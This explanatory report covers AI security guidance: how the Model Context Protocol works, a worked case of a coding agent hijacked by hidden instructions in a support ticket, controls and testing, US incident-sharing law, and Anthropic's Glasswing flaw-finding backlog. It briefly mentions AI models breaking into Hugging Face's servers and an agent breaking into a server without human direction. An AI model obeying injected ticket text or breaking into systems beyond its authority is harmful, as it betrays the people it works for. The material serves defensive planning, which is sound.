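A company should first check whether a customer, insurer or regulator has already named a document, since that determines which baseline to use. If nobody has, the European standard is probably the best general choice. It is final and free, and its numbered provisions are easy to copy into a contract. An American company can use NIST's draft profile to decide what to do first, but promising a customer compliance with it would be unwise because NIST is still rewriting it.

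The choice of detailed documents depends on the system. A company that trains or fine-tunes models on its own data should add the joint data guidance, and one that downloads models should add CoSAI's paper on signing. The Model Context Protocol paper is the most useful for securing agents that use tools. A two-person security team could reasonably ignore the rest for now.

Hardly any data exists on who uses these documents, so popularity is little help in choosing a baseline. CoSAI (2026), a review of the coalition's second year, listed its papers and new partners but gave no number of adopters. The GitHub repository of its agent workstream had 120 stars and 40 forks, which suggests interest from specialists but little more. The UK government reported that 80% of respondents to its 2024 consultation endorsed its plan for a code and a standard, but the respondents were self-selected, and endorsing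 a plan is much easier than carrying out 13 principles.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic developed it with a growing open-source community. Without such a standard, a programmer who wants an assistant to use a database, a calendar and a code repository has to build three separate connections. With MCP, each of these gets a server, which is a program that offers its functions in a standard format. Any assistant that supports the protocol can then use those functions.

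A typical request goes like this:

1. The assistant's software, called the host, opens a connection to each server, and the two sides agree on which features they support.
2. The host asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, the inputs it takes and a description in ordinary language.
3. The host passes these descriptions to the model together with the user's request.
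4. The model selects a tool and fills in the inputs. The host may ask the user to confirm.
5. The server carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before it responds or calls another tool.

The main weakness is in steps 3 and 5. The model receives tool descriptions and results as text in the same stream as its legitimate instructions, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can write in a document, a support ticket or a tool description can therefore attempt prompt injection.

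CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) cites a demonstration involving the database company Supabase, in which researchers showed that instructions in a support ticket could make a coding assistant expose private tables because its MCP server had direct access to the database. The paper also describes a real incident from May 2025, when a flaw at the work-management software company Asana let data cross between customer organizations, affecting up to 1,000 of them.

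OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announced "nearly forty" threats in twelve categories. The paper has all twelve categories, but its numbered list stops at 34 threats. Seven are specific to MCP, eight are older threats that MCP changes or makes worse, and 19 are conventional. A company that already handles conventional security well therefore has a head start on more than half the list.

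### A coding agent that reads support tickets

Suppose a software company has an agent that reads support tickets, diagnoses bugs and changes the code. One MCP server connects it to the ticket system and another to the code repository. A stranger files a ticket about a login problem. Below the complaint, the stranger includes instructions, in white text on a white background, to add a certain software package to the login code and delete the test that would catch it.

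The attack mainly exploits the fourth category below, but the damage depends on several others.

| CoSAI's category | How it could arise here |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | The agent uses an engineer's login, so nobody can tell which of them made a change |
| 2. Access control | The agent can write to every repository when it needs only one |
| 3. Input checking | A file name in a ticket leads the server to open a file outside the project |
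| 4. Data mistaken for instructions | The agent acts on the hidden text in the ticket |
| 5. Confidentiality | The agent copies customer data or a password into the code |
| 6. Integrity | Someone alters a tool's description after the company has approved it |
| 7. Sessions and transport | An attacker on the network steals the token for the agent's session |
| 8. Network isolation | The server accepts connections from outside the company |
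| 9. Misplaced trust | The server's developer relies on the model to refuse harmful requests, or staff approve them without reading |
| 10. Resource limits | Someone files thousands of tickets and runs up the bill for the model |
| 11. Supply chain | An engineer installs a fake ticket server with a name close to the real one |
| 12. Logging | Nobody can reconstruct which ticket led to which change |

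### Choosing the controls

Permissions should come first because they limit the damage when other controls fail. This agent needs to read one ticket queue and one repository, and to propose changes to that repository. It does not need to accept its own proposals, edit the release scripts or read stored passwords. With these limits, the stranger's instructions can at worst produce a bad proposal, which takes effect only if a person accepts it.

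CoSAI also recommends giving each tool a single purpose, such as running a prepared database query instead of any query. Here, the repository server should have a tool for proposing a change, and no tool that runs arbitrary commands. The agent should have its own identity and short-lived tokens. CoSAI warns against passing a user's token through to other services. The server should exchange it for one with narrower rights, which also leaves a record of who asked for what.

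The company can make the hidden text less likely to work, for instance by giving the agent only the ticket's product version, error code and steps to reproduce the bug. It can also add software that looks for injected instructions. Neither is a complete defense, since an attacker can write instructions into the steps.

Testing can give a rough idea of the remaining risk. Suppose the company plants harmless instructions in 200 test tickets and the agent follows none of them. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 in 200) at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who filed 100 hostile tickets would have roughly a 78% chance of at least one success. That chance could be higher if the attacker is more inventive than the testers.

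Requiring one careful human review before a change enters the main code is better than relying on prompts that ask the user to confirm each action. Many hosts offer these prompts, but users can generally turn them off, and people who see dozens a day stop reading them. It is also better to enforce the review in the repository's settings, where neither the agent nor a hurried engineer can skip it.

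Some of CoSAI's recommendations can wait. For example, CoSAI says in one list that organizations "must" run MCP servers and clients in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot normally read. These help against a dishonest cloud operator but not against a poisoned ticket, because the agent would follow the hidden instructions inside the protected area too. This company more urgently needs an ordinary sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections. CoSAI warns that the containers often used to run MCP servers are not a strong enough barrier by themselves.

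For each control, somebody should try to break it and keep the result:

| Control | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Own identity and short-lived tokens | Staff pick a past change at random and trace it to a ticket, an agent and a person; an expired token fails |
| Minimum permissions | A list of permissions exported from the repository system, not copied from a policy; test attempts to write to the main code and to another repository fail |
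| Single-purpose tools | The server's actual tool list matches the approved one, and requests with unexpected inputs fail |
| Filtering of tickets | Results of the planted-instruction test, repeated after each change of model |
| Sandbox | A test program inside it cannot read an engineer's files or reach an unapproved address |
| Approved servers with fixed, signed versions | Installation fails after a tester alters one file |
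| Review before merging | The repository's records show a human reviewer for every change, and reviewers catch a flaw planted for the test |
| Limits on use | A burst of test tickets stops at the spending cap |
| Logs | Someone who did not run the test attack can reconstruct it from the logs |

The company needs to repeat the tests because the system will change even if the company doesn't change its own settings. The supplier may update the model, and an MCP server can add tools that nobody has reviewed. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing its security again.

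### How a completed checklist can miss the problem

Suppose the same company had worked from a checklist based on the European standard. It has a risk assessment for the agent's permissions, an inventory that lists both servers, logs, and trained staff. The company has completed every item on the checklist, but the agent can still write to all 40 of the company's repositories.

This can happen innocently. During the trial, an engineer gave the agent broad access because nobody knew yet which repositories it would need. The risk assessment described that access as necessary "for functionality", which was true at the time. After the trial, the agent worked on only one repository, but nobody narrowed the token's access. A few months later, the person filling in the checklist looked for a risk assessment and found this one, which was out of date.

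A narrow token can also give a false impression of how much access an agent has. An MCP server running on an engineer's own computer typically has the same privileges as the engineer. The repository token may permit changes in only one place while the server can read every file on the machine, including the engineer's saved passwords. A checklist that covers only the agent's token will not reveal this wider access.

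To find excess access, the company exports the agent's permissions from each connected system, including those of the account that runs the server, and compares them with a month of logs showing what the agent has done. If the agent can write to 40 repositories and has used only one, the company should remove access to the other 39 and see whether anything breaks. The person who does this should be able to change the permissions immediately. Otherwise, the excess access may be recorded in the risk register but not removed.

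## Reporting an AI security incident, and the law that protects those who share

Suppose the hidden text in the support ticket gets past every control, and the coding agent adds the stranger's package to the login code. While the company is still cleaning up, it has to decide whom to tell. Its contracts may require it to notify customers, and US state laws require notice if certain personal data has leaked. But most companies can choose whether to tell the federal government or other firms how the attack worked. CISA has a playbook for companies that want to do so, and the 2015 sharing law protects much of what they would share. However, Congress has been renewing that law for short periods, and the current extension ends on December 11, 2026.

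### What the playbook asks for

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how organizations that develop, supply or use AI can share information through the JCDC. Everything in it is voluntary, and it covers only cybersecurity. Other channels handle problems such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a hiring tool that discriminates.

CISA based the playbook on two tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss what they would do at each stage of an invented incident. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims included seeing how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, and what they would need to share beyond the details of a conventional attack. The second exercise tested a draft of the playbook on AI companies and on operators of critical infrastructure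 that were adding AI to their systems. An exercise like this is a good way to find out whether participants know whom to call, but it doesn't reliably show whether a company would report a real incident, because companies don't risk losing customers over an invented one.

The playbook distinguishes routine sharing from incident reports. Routine sharing covers malicious activity, trends and assessments, including drafts not yet published. For an incident or a vulnerability, CISA provides a checklist with nine headings, from a description of the event to technical analysis. It advises partners to share "early and often" and accepts incomplete checklists.

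The channel depends on who is reporting and what they have:

- JCDC partners can email the checklist to the JCDC. Companies that are not partners can also write to its mailbox.
- Anyone can use CISA's web form, which is encrypted. Partners who use it should also email their JCDC representative.
- Code or instructions that demonstrate an unpublished flaw should go through CISA's separate form for vulnerabilities, because they could help attackers. (Gold Eagle, the government's newer clearinghouse for software flaws, is separate again.)

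A company should decide how it will report an incident before one happens. If the attacker may still be reading the company's email, the web form or a phone call is safer than a detailed message from a compromised account.

### Handling marks, and what CISA does with a report

The sender marks a report under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labeling scheme that security teams use worldwide, to set how widely recipients may share it.

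| Mark | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

It is usually better to split the report in two than to mark everything red, as a cautious lawyer will want to do, because CISA cannot use an all-red report to warn the next victim. The company can mark the attacker's internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files green, since other companies need them and they reveal little about the sender. It can keep the account of how the attacker got in, and what the company failed to notice, amber or red.

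CISA first triages and checks the information it receives, combines it with other reports, removes the source's identity and adds context. It may then notify other victims, share ways of detecting the attack, publish an advisory, or work with partners to disrupt the attacker's servers. Within the limits of the mark, it may also pass the information to companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign partners.

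How much of this happens depends on CISA's resources. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership group for sharing threat intelligence, has noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the past year. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he attributed the drop to lower staffing and funding. A company that reports an attack should therefore continue its own response without counting on CISA's help.

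### A worked example: the compromised PyTorch component

One of the playbook's examples comes from a real attack on PyTorch, a free software library widely used to build AI models. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software, giving it the same name as a component that PyTorch's test builds needed. When programmers installed a test build on Linux, their computers fetched the attacker's package instead of the real one. PyTorch's maintainers reported that this went on for about five days and that the malicious code collected files, including login keys, from the computers where it ran.

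Imagine a company that had installed the package on a server where it was training a model. It could fill in CISA's checklist like this:

| Heading | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed incident that the company observed directly: a malicious package replaced a PyTorch component |
| How the company detected it | An engineer read PyTorch's notice and found the package; the report gives the file's fingerprint, the address it contacted and the times |
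| Vulnerabilities | The installer preferred the public index when two packages shared a name |
| Affected AI systems | The version of PyTorch, the model in training, and the software and interfaces connected to it |
| Affected users | Four engineers whose login keys were on the server; no known customers |
| Broader impacts | No sign yet that anyone has used the keys to reach other systems |
| Mitigations | Removed the package, replaced the keys and rebuilt the server |
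| Attribution | Unknown |
| Technical analysis | How the code collected and sent the files, and whether anyone had reported it before |

The company could complete the first two rows, which other companies need most, within an hour or so. The fingerprint lets those companies search their own servers the same day. "Broader impacts" might take weeks, since the company has to go through the logs of every system the stolen keys could open.

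Most of this incident report would be the same for a server running other software, such as a payroll program. The hardest question specific to AI is whether the attacker changed the model or its training data as well as reading files. If the company stored signed copies of both, it can compare them with what is on the server now. Otherwise, it may have to retrain the model from clean data or accept some uncertainty.

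For a prompt injection, the headings about AI matter more. CISA asks for the malicious prompt and the model's response, to show that the attack worked. It also asks which outside systems the model could reach. The software company in the support-ticket example could answer this from its exported list of permissions.

### Sector centers and the planned AI-ISAC

A company can also report to the ISAC for its sector. A hospital's security team, for example, probably already reads alerts from the health sector's ISAC, and may find it easier to confide in other hospitals than in a federal agency.

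In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would lead with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Cyber Director. It would share information about threats to AI across critical infrastructure sectors. The plan set no opening date, so a company with an incident to report should not wait for the center. Before joining, a company should ask who may read members' reports and whether those reports could reach a regulator.

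A separate private organization also uses the name "AI-ISAC", so anyone invited to join should check which of the two sent the invitation.

The IT-ISAC, the center for the information technology sector, has argued that the government should use existing centers rather than create a new one. It has an interest in the outcome, because a new center could compete with it for members, but its case is reasonable. Companies share awkward information with people they trust, and a new center would have to earn that trust. Many AI incidents, like the PyTorch attack, are also ordinary security incidents that existing centers know how to handle.

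The argument is weaker for attacks on the models themselves. If a new form of prompt injection works on a model used in hospitals, banks and power companies, each sector's center may see a few odd cases and miss the pattern. The model's developer is best placed to fix the problem but may not belong to any of those centers. The existing centers could solve this by pooling their AI reports, which would probably be quicker than building a new center.

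### When reporting becomes compulsory

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It requires certain operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. If a company does not report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the attorney general, who can sue.

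These duties take effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 316,000 organizations. Businesses complained that it was too broad and overlapped with other reporting rules. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Operators should check the rule's status now, because the 72-hour reporting deadline is too short for them to first work out whether the rule applies.

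| Channel | Who reports | Deadline | If a company does not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | Anyone who wants to | None | Nothing |
| Sector ISAC | Members | Whatever the membership agreement specifies, if anything | Depends on the agreement |
| Mandatory rule, once in effect | Covered operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Subpoena and possible lawsuit |

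Companies that operate in Europe also face separate reporting deadlines there.

The US government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so the rule could apply to large AI developers as well as to power companies and hospitals. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an incident is an event that jeopardizes a system or its information "without lawful authority". The definition does not require a human attacker, so an AI agent that breaks into a server without human direction could cause a reportable incident.

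The 72-hour reporting deadline suits some AI incidents better than others. A company usually knows fairly soon that someone has stolen an administrator's password, but if someone poisons its training data, months may pass before anyone suspects that an attack caused the model's odd behavior. The 72 hours start only when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a late discovery need not break the rule. However, the government may learn about the attacks that take longest to detect long after other companies have trained on the same data.

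### When an incident becomes public first

A company can also disclose an incident directly to the public, as OpenAI did in July 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face's servers. Sometimes an outsider discloses it first. For example, a security firm might announce that it has entered an AI developer's business systems through a third party's software. The developer might admit the breach but say that the firm exaggerated the damage and broke the rules of the developer's bug bounty, a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

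The public would then have two accounts, both from parties with reputations at stake. Other customers of the third-party software would want to know whether someone could get into their own systems the same way. An ISAC or the JCDC could give them the technical details without first deciding who behaved well.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

A company's lawyers may object to sharing anything because a customer could sue over the release of its data, a competitor could allege collusion, or a journalist could obtain the report through a public records request. The 2015 sharing law addresses each of these concerns if the shared information is a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure".

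A cyber threat indicator, under the U.S. Code, is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- probing of a system for weaknesses
- a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, including unusual activity that suggests one exists
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker unwittingly
- an attacker's remote control of a system
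- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including what information the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability, such as a filter that blocks a known malicious prompt. The definition excludes measures that destroy, substantially harm or gain unauthorized access to other people's systems. For instance, this law does not authorize a developer to break into a thief's server and delete its stolen weights.

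Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies may share indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Several protections come with this permission:

| Concern | What the law provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving the information | It covers the sharing, so customers can still sue over the breach itself |
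| Antitrust claims | Competitors may exchange the information and help each other against threats | It gives no cover for fixing prices or dividing up a market |
| Public records requests | Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the information | A criminal case may still require disclosure |
| Trade secrets and legal privilege | Sharing with the federal government does not waive them | To have the material treated as proprietary, the company must label it so |
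| Regulators | They may not use the information against a company's lawful activities | They may use it to help write cybersecurity rules |

The government may use the information it receives only for purposes listed in the law. Besides cybersecurity, these include responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

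The U.S. Code generally protects a company from lawsuits over sharing with the federal government only if the company uses the process DHS runs for this purpose, which can take email, a web form or an automated feed. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared, and for a regulated company's talks with its regulator. A company that instead emails the details to a contact at another agency may lose this protection, though it remains free to report a crime. Companies may want to ask CISA before an incident whether a particular JCDC mailbox counts as part of the DHS process. The requirement to use that process does not apply to sharing with an ISAC or another company.

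Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is there and that does not relate directly to the threat. It can do this manually or with software set up for the job. It must also protect indicators from unauthorized access and respect any lawful restrictions the sender placed on them, which arguably gives the Traffic Light marks some legal force between companies.

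The law creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning, and a company that shares an indicator gains no right to receive one in return.

### Whether evidence from AI attacks qualifies

Congress wrote these definitions years before chatbots were common. CISA says in the playbook that the law protects AI-related information to the extent that it fits them. Some information on the checklist might not fit, such as a full account of a model's architecture when the attack was unrelated to it.

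There is a strong case that the law protects sharing a malicious prompt, such as hidden text that makes an email assistant forward a user's files. The text is a method of exploiting a vulnerability, and it threatens the confidentiality of information on a system. The company can share the prompt and the part of the response that shows it worked, but should remove the names and messages of people whose email happened to be in the conversation.

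It is less clear whether the law covers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. A jailbreak that only makes the chatbot write something offensive doesn't attack anyone's system or data, and the definition of a threat also excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A jailbreak that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's data would qualify. The difficult cases are in between, such as a prompt that gets a model to write malware. The malware is an indicator once someone uses it, but the prompt's status may depend on whether the model's refusal training counts as a "security control". That term is defined in terms of protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, and refusal training often has other purposes.

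When a dataset is poisoned, the attack probably qualifies, but the dataset as a whole probably does not. If an intruder altered training files in a company's storage, that is an unauthorized effort to harm the integrity of its information. If the attacker instead edited a public web page that the company later collected, the attacker may have been allowed to make the edit, so the company would also have to point to the effect on the model.

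In either case, the law protects information necessary to describe the threat. A few altered records, the phrase that triggers the bad behavior, and the files' fingerprints and source would usually be enough. Sending a million records would be hard to justify as necessary and would make personal data much harder to find. Ordinary data drift, with no attacker, would not be a threat, though it might reveal a vulnerability.

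An intruder who downloads a model's weights has plainly attacked an information system. Distillation, another way to copy a model, is a more doubtful case, because the copier sends questions through accounts that may be open to any paying customer, and the developer's own servers return the answers. The copier could argue that it only broke the terms of service.

The developer has some good replies. The exclusion covers *consumer* terms, and a company that sends millions of questions through a business account is hardly a consumer. If the copier also used stolen credentials or fake identities to get around a ban, it did more than break the terms. But the law's term for probing, "malicious reconnaissance", doesn't help the developer, because it means looking for security vulnerabilities, while a distiller is after the model's abilities.

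This uncertainty matters because the companies that most need to share information about distillation are direct competitors. Suppose four developers exchange lists of suspicious accounts and all block them. The antitrust exemption applies if the lists are cyber threat indicators, but otherwise a blocked customer could accuse the four of a boycott. The developers would face less legal risk if they shared technical evidence of stolen credentials or evasion and each decided separately whom to block.

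Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI security needs, but he wanted Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks. That seems right, because a cautious company may not share information on the day of an attack if its legal protection depends on an argument that would only probably win in court.

### Lapses, extensions and the dispute in the Senate

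The 2015 law came with an end date of September 30, 2025. Since then it has depended on temporary funding bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, puts the number at "a handful". The main dates are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 | The law takes effect |
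| October 1, 2025 | It lapses as a government shutdown begins |
| November 2025 | A temporary funding bill restores it until January 30, 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | It lapses again, for a few days |
| February 2026 | Congress restores it until the end of September |
| September 2026 | Another temporary bill moves the end date to December 11 |
| December 8, 2026 | House leaders introduce a funding bill that includes a further extension |

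DiMolfetta (2026) reported the September extension in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The December bill would fund the government through March 19, 2027, but Congress had not passed it as of December 8, so the law was still due to expire at the end of that week.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it included his free speech amendment, which would make it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies into restricting what people post. He objects to CISA's contacts with those companies during the Biden administration about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

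Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, calls Paul "the impediment" and accuses him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its acronym, CISA. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035, one without changes. The other would also have retroactively protected companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse.

The text of the law mostly supports Peters. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, so a political post cannot be a threat indicator just because officials dislike it. This does not fully answer Paul's complaint, because officials can press a platform to remove posts without using the 2015 law. But that pressure is a separate problem, and Paul is using a law with broad support as leverage to address it.

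That support extends beyond Peters. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a renewal through 2035, though the full House has not taken it up. Matishak reports that the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November 2026 to include one in the annual defense bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) described the standoff as more than a year old.

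The prospects for renewal look better in 2027. Democrats will then control the Senate, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of Peters's original bill, to lead the committee. Supporters will still have to decide how long a renewal they want. A ten-year renewal would give companies certainty but might leave the 2015 definitions in place until 2035. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give Congress time to update it for AI.

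The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Daniel has not seen "too much change" among companies that already share, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting. This is one person's impression, but his organization is well placed to notice a change.

A lapse removes the special permission and the protections for sharing, but does not make sharing illegal. Privacy, antitrust and public records laws then apply as they would to any other information. Under the U.S. Code, the protections continue for whatever a company shared before the law expired, so companies should record the date and time of everything they share. They should also have a fallback, such as an ISAC agreement with its own confidentiality terms, and decide in advance who can approve sharing during a lapse.

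### Private meetings between companies and the government

Companies and officials need to discuss more than threat indicators. For example, hospitals and banks might want to plan with the government how to keep working if a large AI provider failed, and little of that discussion would count as an indicator. When federal officials seek advice from an outside group, the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires public notice and open meetings, which is a problem if the group needs to discuss a hospital's weaknesses.

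The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council solved this problem for 19 years. DHS set it up in March 2006 and exempted it from the open-meetings law, as CISA explained when it renewed the council's charter in 2024. The Trump administration abruptly closed it in March 2025, which alarmed infrastructure operators, according to Smart Cities Dive. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association later told Congress that the council's liability protections had been critical to open discussion, CyberScoop reported.

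The replacement came after 16 months, on July 1, 2026, when DHS published a notice establishing the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026) describes it as an advisory body whose councils make recommendations to the secretary of homeland security through CISA's director. CISA appoints the members from industry, trade associations, state and local governments and elsewhere. The councils cover individual sectors, industries, regions, and threats that cross sectors.

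Meetings can again take place in private. In its notice, DHS justified the exemption by citing "the sensitive nature of the subject matter", CyberScoop reported. The initial term is two years, according to ExecutiveGov, and the secretary may extend it.

A commentary in CyberScoop argues that the new design is better because the old one kept each sector in its own group, while a flaw in one cloud service can now harm hospitals, pipelines and banks at the same time. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which many sectors buy from the same few developers. A cross-sector council would be a sensible place to discuss these models if CISA appoints people who understand both the models and the organizations that use them.

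Because these meetings are private, outsiders cannot easily see what large companies are asking the government to do. The exemption from open-meeting rules does not exempt participants from antitrust law, so competitors who exchange threat data at a council meeting should still check that the data qualifies under the 2015 law and that the law is in force that day.

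## Finding and fixing software flaws across critical infrastructure

Fixing a software flaw before an attacker uses it prevents an incident. AI models have made finding flaws much faster. In the year to November 2026, Anthropic's models identified nearly 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, and the volunteers and companies that maintain the software have fixed a few hundred of them. Gold Eagle is meant to help with this kind of backlog, but the US government has disclosed little about its results.

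### From discovery to disclosure

One of these flaws was in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from general release, found the flaw and wrote a working attack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have forged the certificates that prove a website's identity and used them to run a convincing fake of a bank's site.

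Under Anthropic's process, a flaw like this normally goes through seven steps:

1. Discovery: the model searches the code and produces a candidate, meaning a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked.
2. Validation: one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and rates its severity. Someone also checks whether a fix already exists.
3. Private notice: the firm or Anthropic sends a report to the software's maintainers. Giving them time to fix a flaw before publishing it is called coordinated disclosure.
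4. Ranking: the maintainers decide how serious the flaw is and what to fix first.
5. Patch: the maintainers write, test and release a fix. In May 2026 this took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found.
6. Installation: manufacturers that build wolfSSL into their products add the fix to their own updates, and banks, hospitals and other customers install those.
7. Publication: the finder publishes the details, usually 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, if the patch comes first. The flaw also gets an entry in CVE, the shared public list of known flaws. This one is CVE-2026-5194.

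The seventh step can come before the sixth is complete, because the deadline applies whether or not a hospital has installed the fix. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore a report indefinitely while attackers found the same flaw on their own. But attackers can also learn where to look from the published details, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they can now use AI to write an attack within minutes of a flaw's discovery. Anthropic can extend the deadline by 14 days if the maintainers are making progress, according to a review of Anthropic's policy by VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws.

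Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding before it notifies the maintainers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not changed them.

Software companies need a process for receiving such reports. On July 15, 2026, CISA, the NSA and their British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts published voluntary guidance on setting one up, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

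### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give defenders a head start with its Mythos Preview model before other developers had similar ones. About 50 organizations received access at first. They included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). The partners mainly searched their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The program was private, so a utility that Anthropic did not choose had no right to join.

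Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic admitted more organizations to the project in June. In October, the company merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. The combined program has three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

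After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla's result is the most encouraging because it includes repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

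Most of the partners' repairs are invisible from outside. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's public figures cover only open-source software, so they leave out whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes in its own products. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
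| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went straight to maintainers, and some of these may be false alarms. "Patched" means the maintainers have released a fix, which users may not have installed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that maintainers had been told of another 4,866. By this count, they had fixed about 4% (217 of 5,083). Anthropic counts 629 patches, or about 12% of the flaws it has reported.

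The difference probably comes from timing. Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger in September for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and could sort the 202 fixed flaws by project. Anthropic names a project only after the disclosure window closes, so a recently patched flaw would count toward the 629 but not yet toward the 217. That makes 12% the better estimate of repairs. It is still low, although the 90 days had not run out for many of the reports.

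Companies that search their own code have done better. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. They could change their own code as soon as they found a problem. Open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Poor reports also take up maintainers' time. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the reports they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were awaiting assessment. The Atlantic Council notes that curl's rate of security reports from all sources had doubled in a year.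 Cornelißen writes that since October 26 curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public.

Anthropic is short of reviewers too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws in October, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic responded with a free scanner that sends reports to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but it rules out the projects that are furthest behind on fixing them.

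### How the backlog grows

Suppose a small project receives 20 valid flaw reports a month and can fix eight. The queue grows by 12 a month, so after half a year 72 flaws are waiting. If the maintainers fix them in the order they arrived, a flaw reported at that point will wait nine months for a fix.

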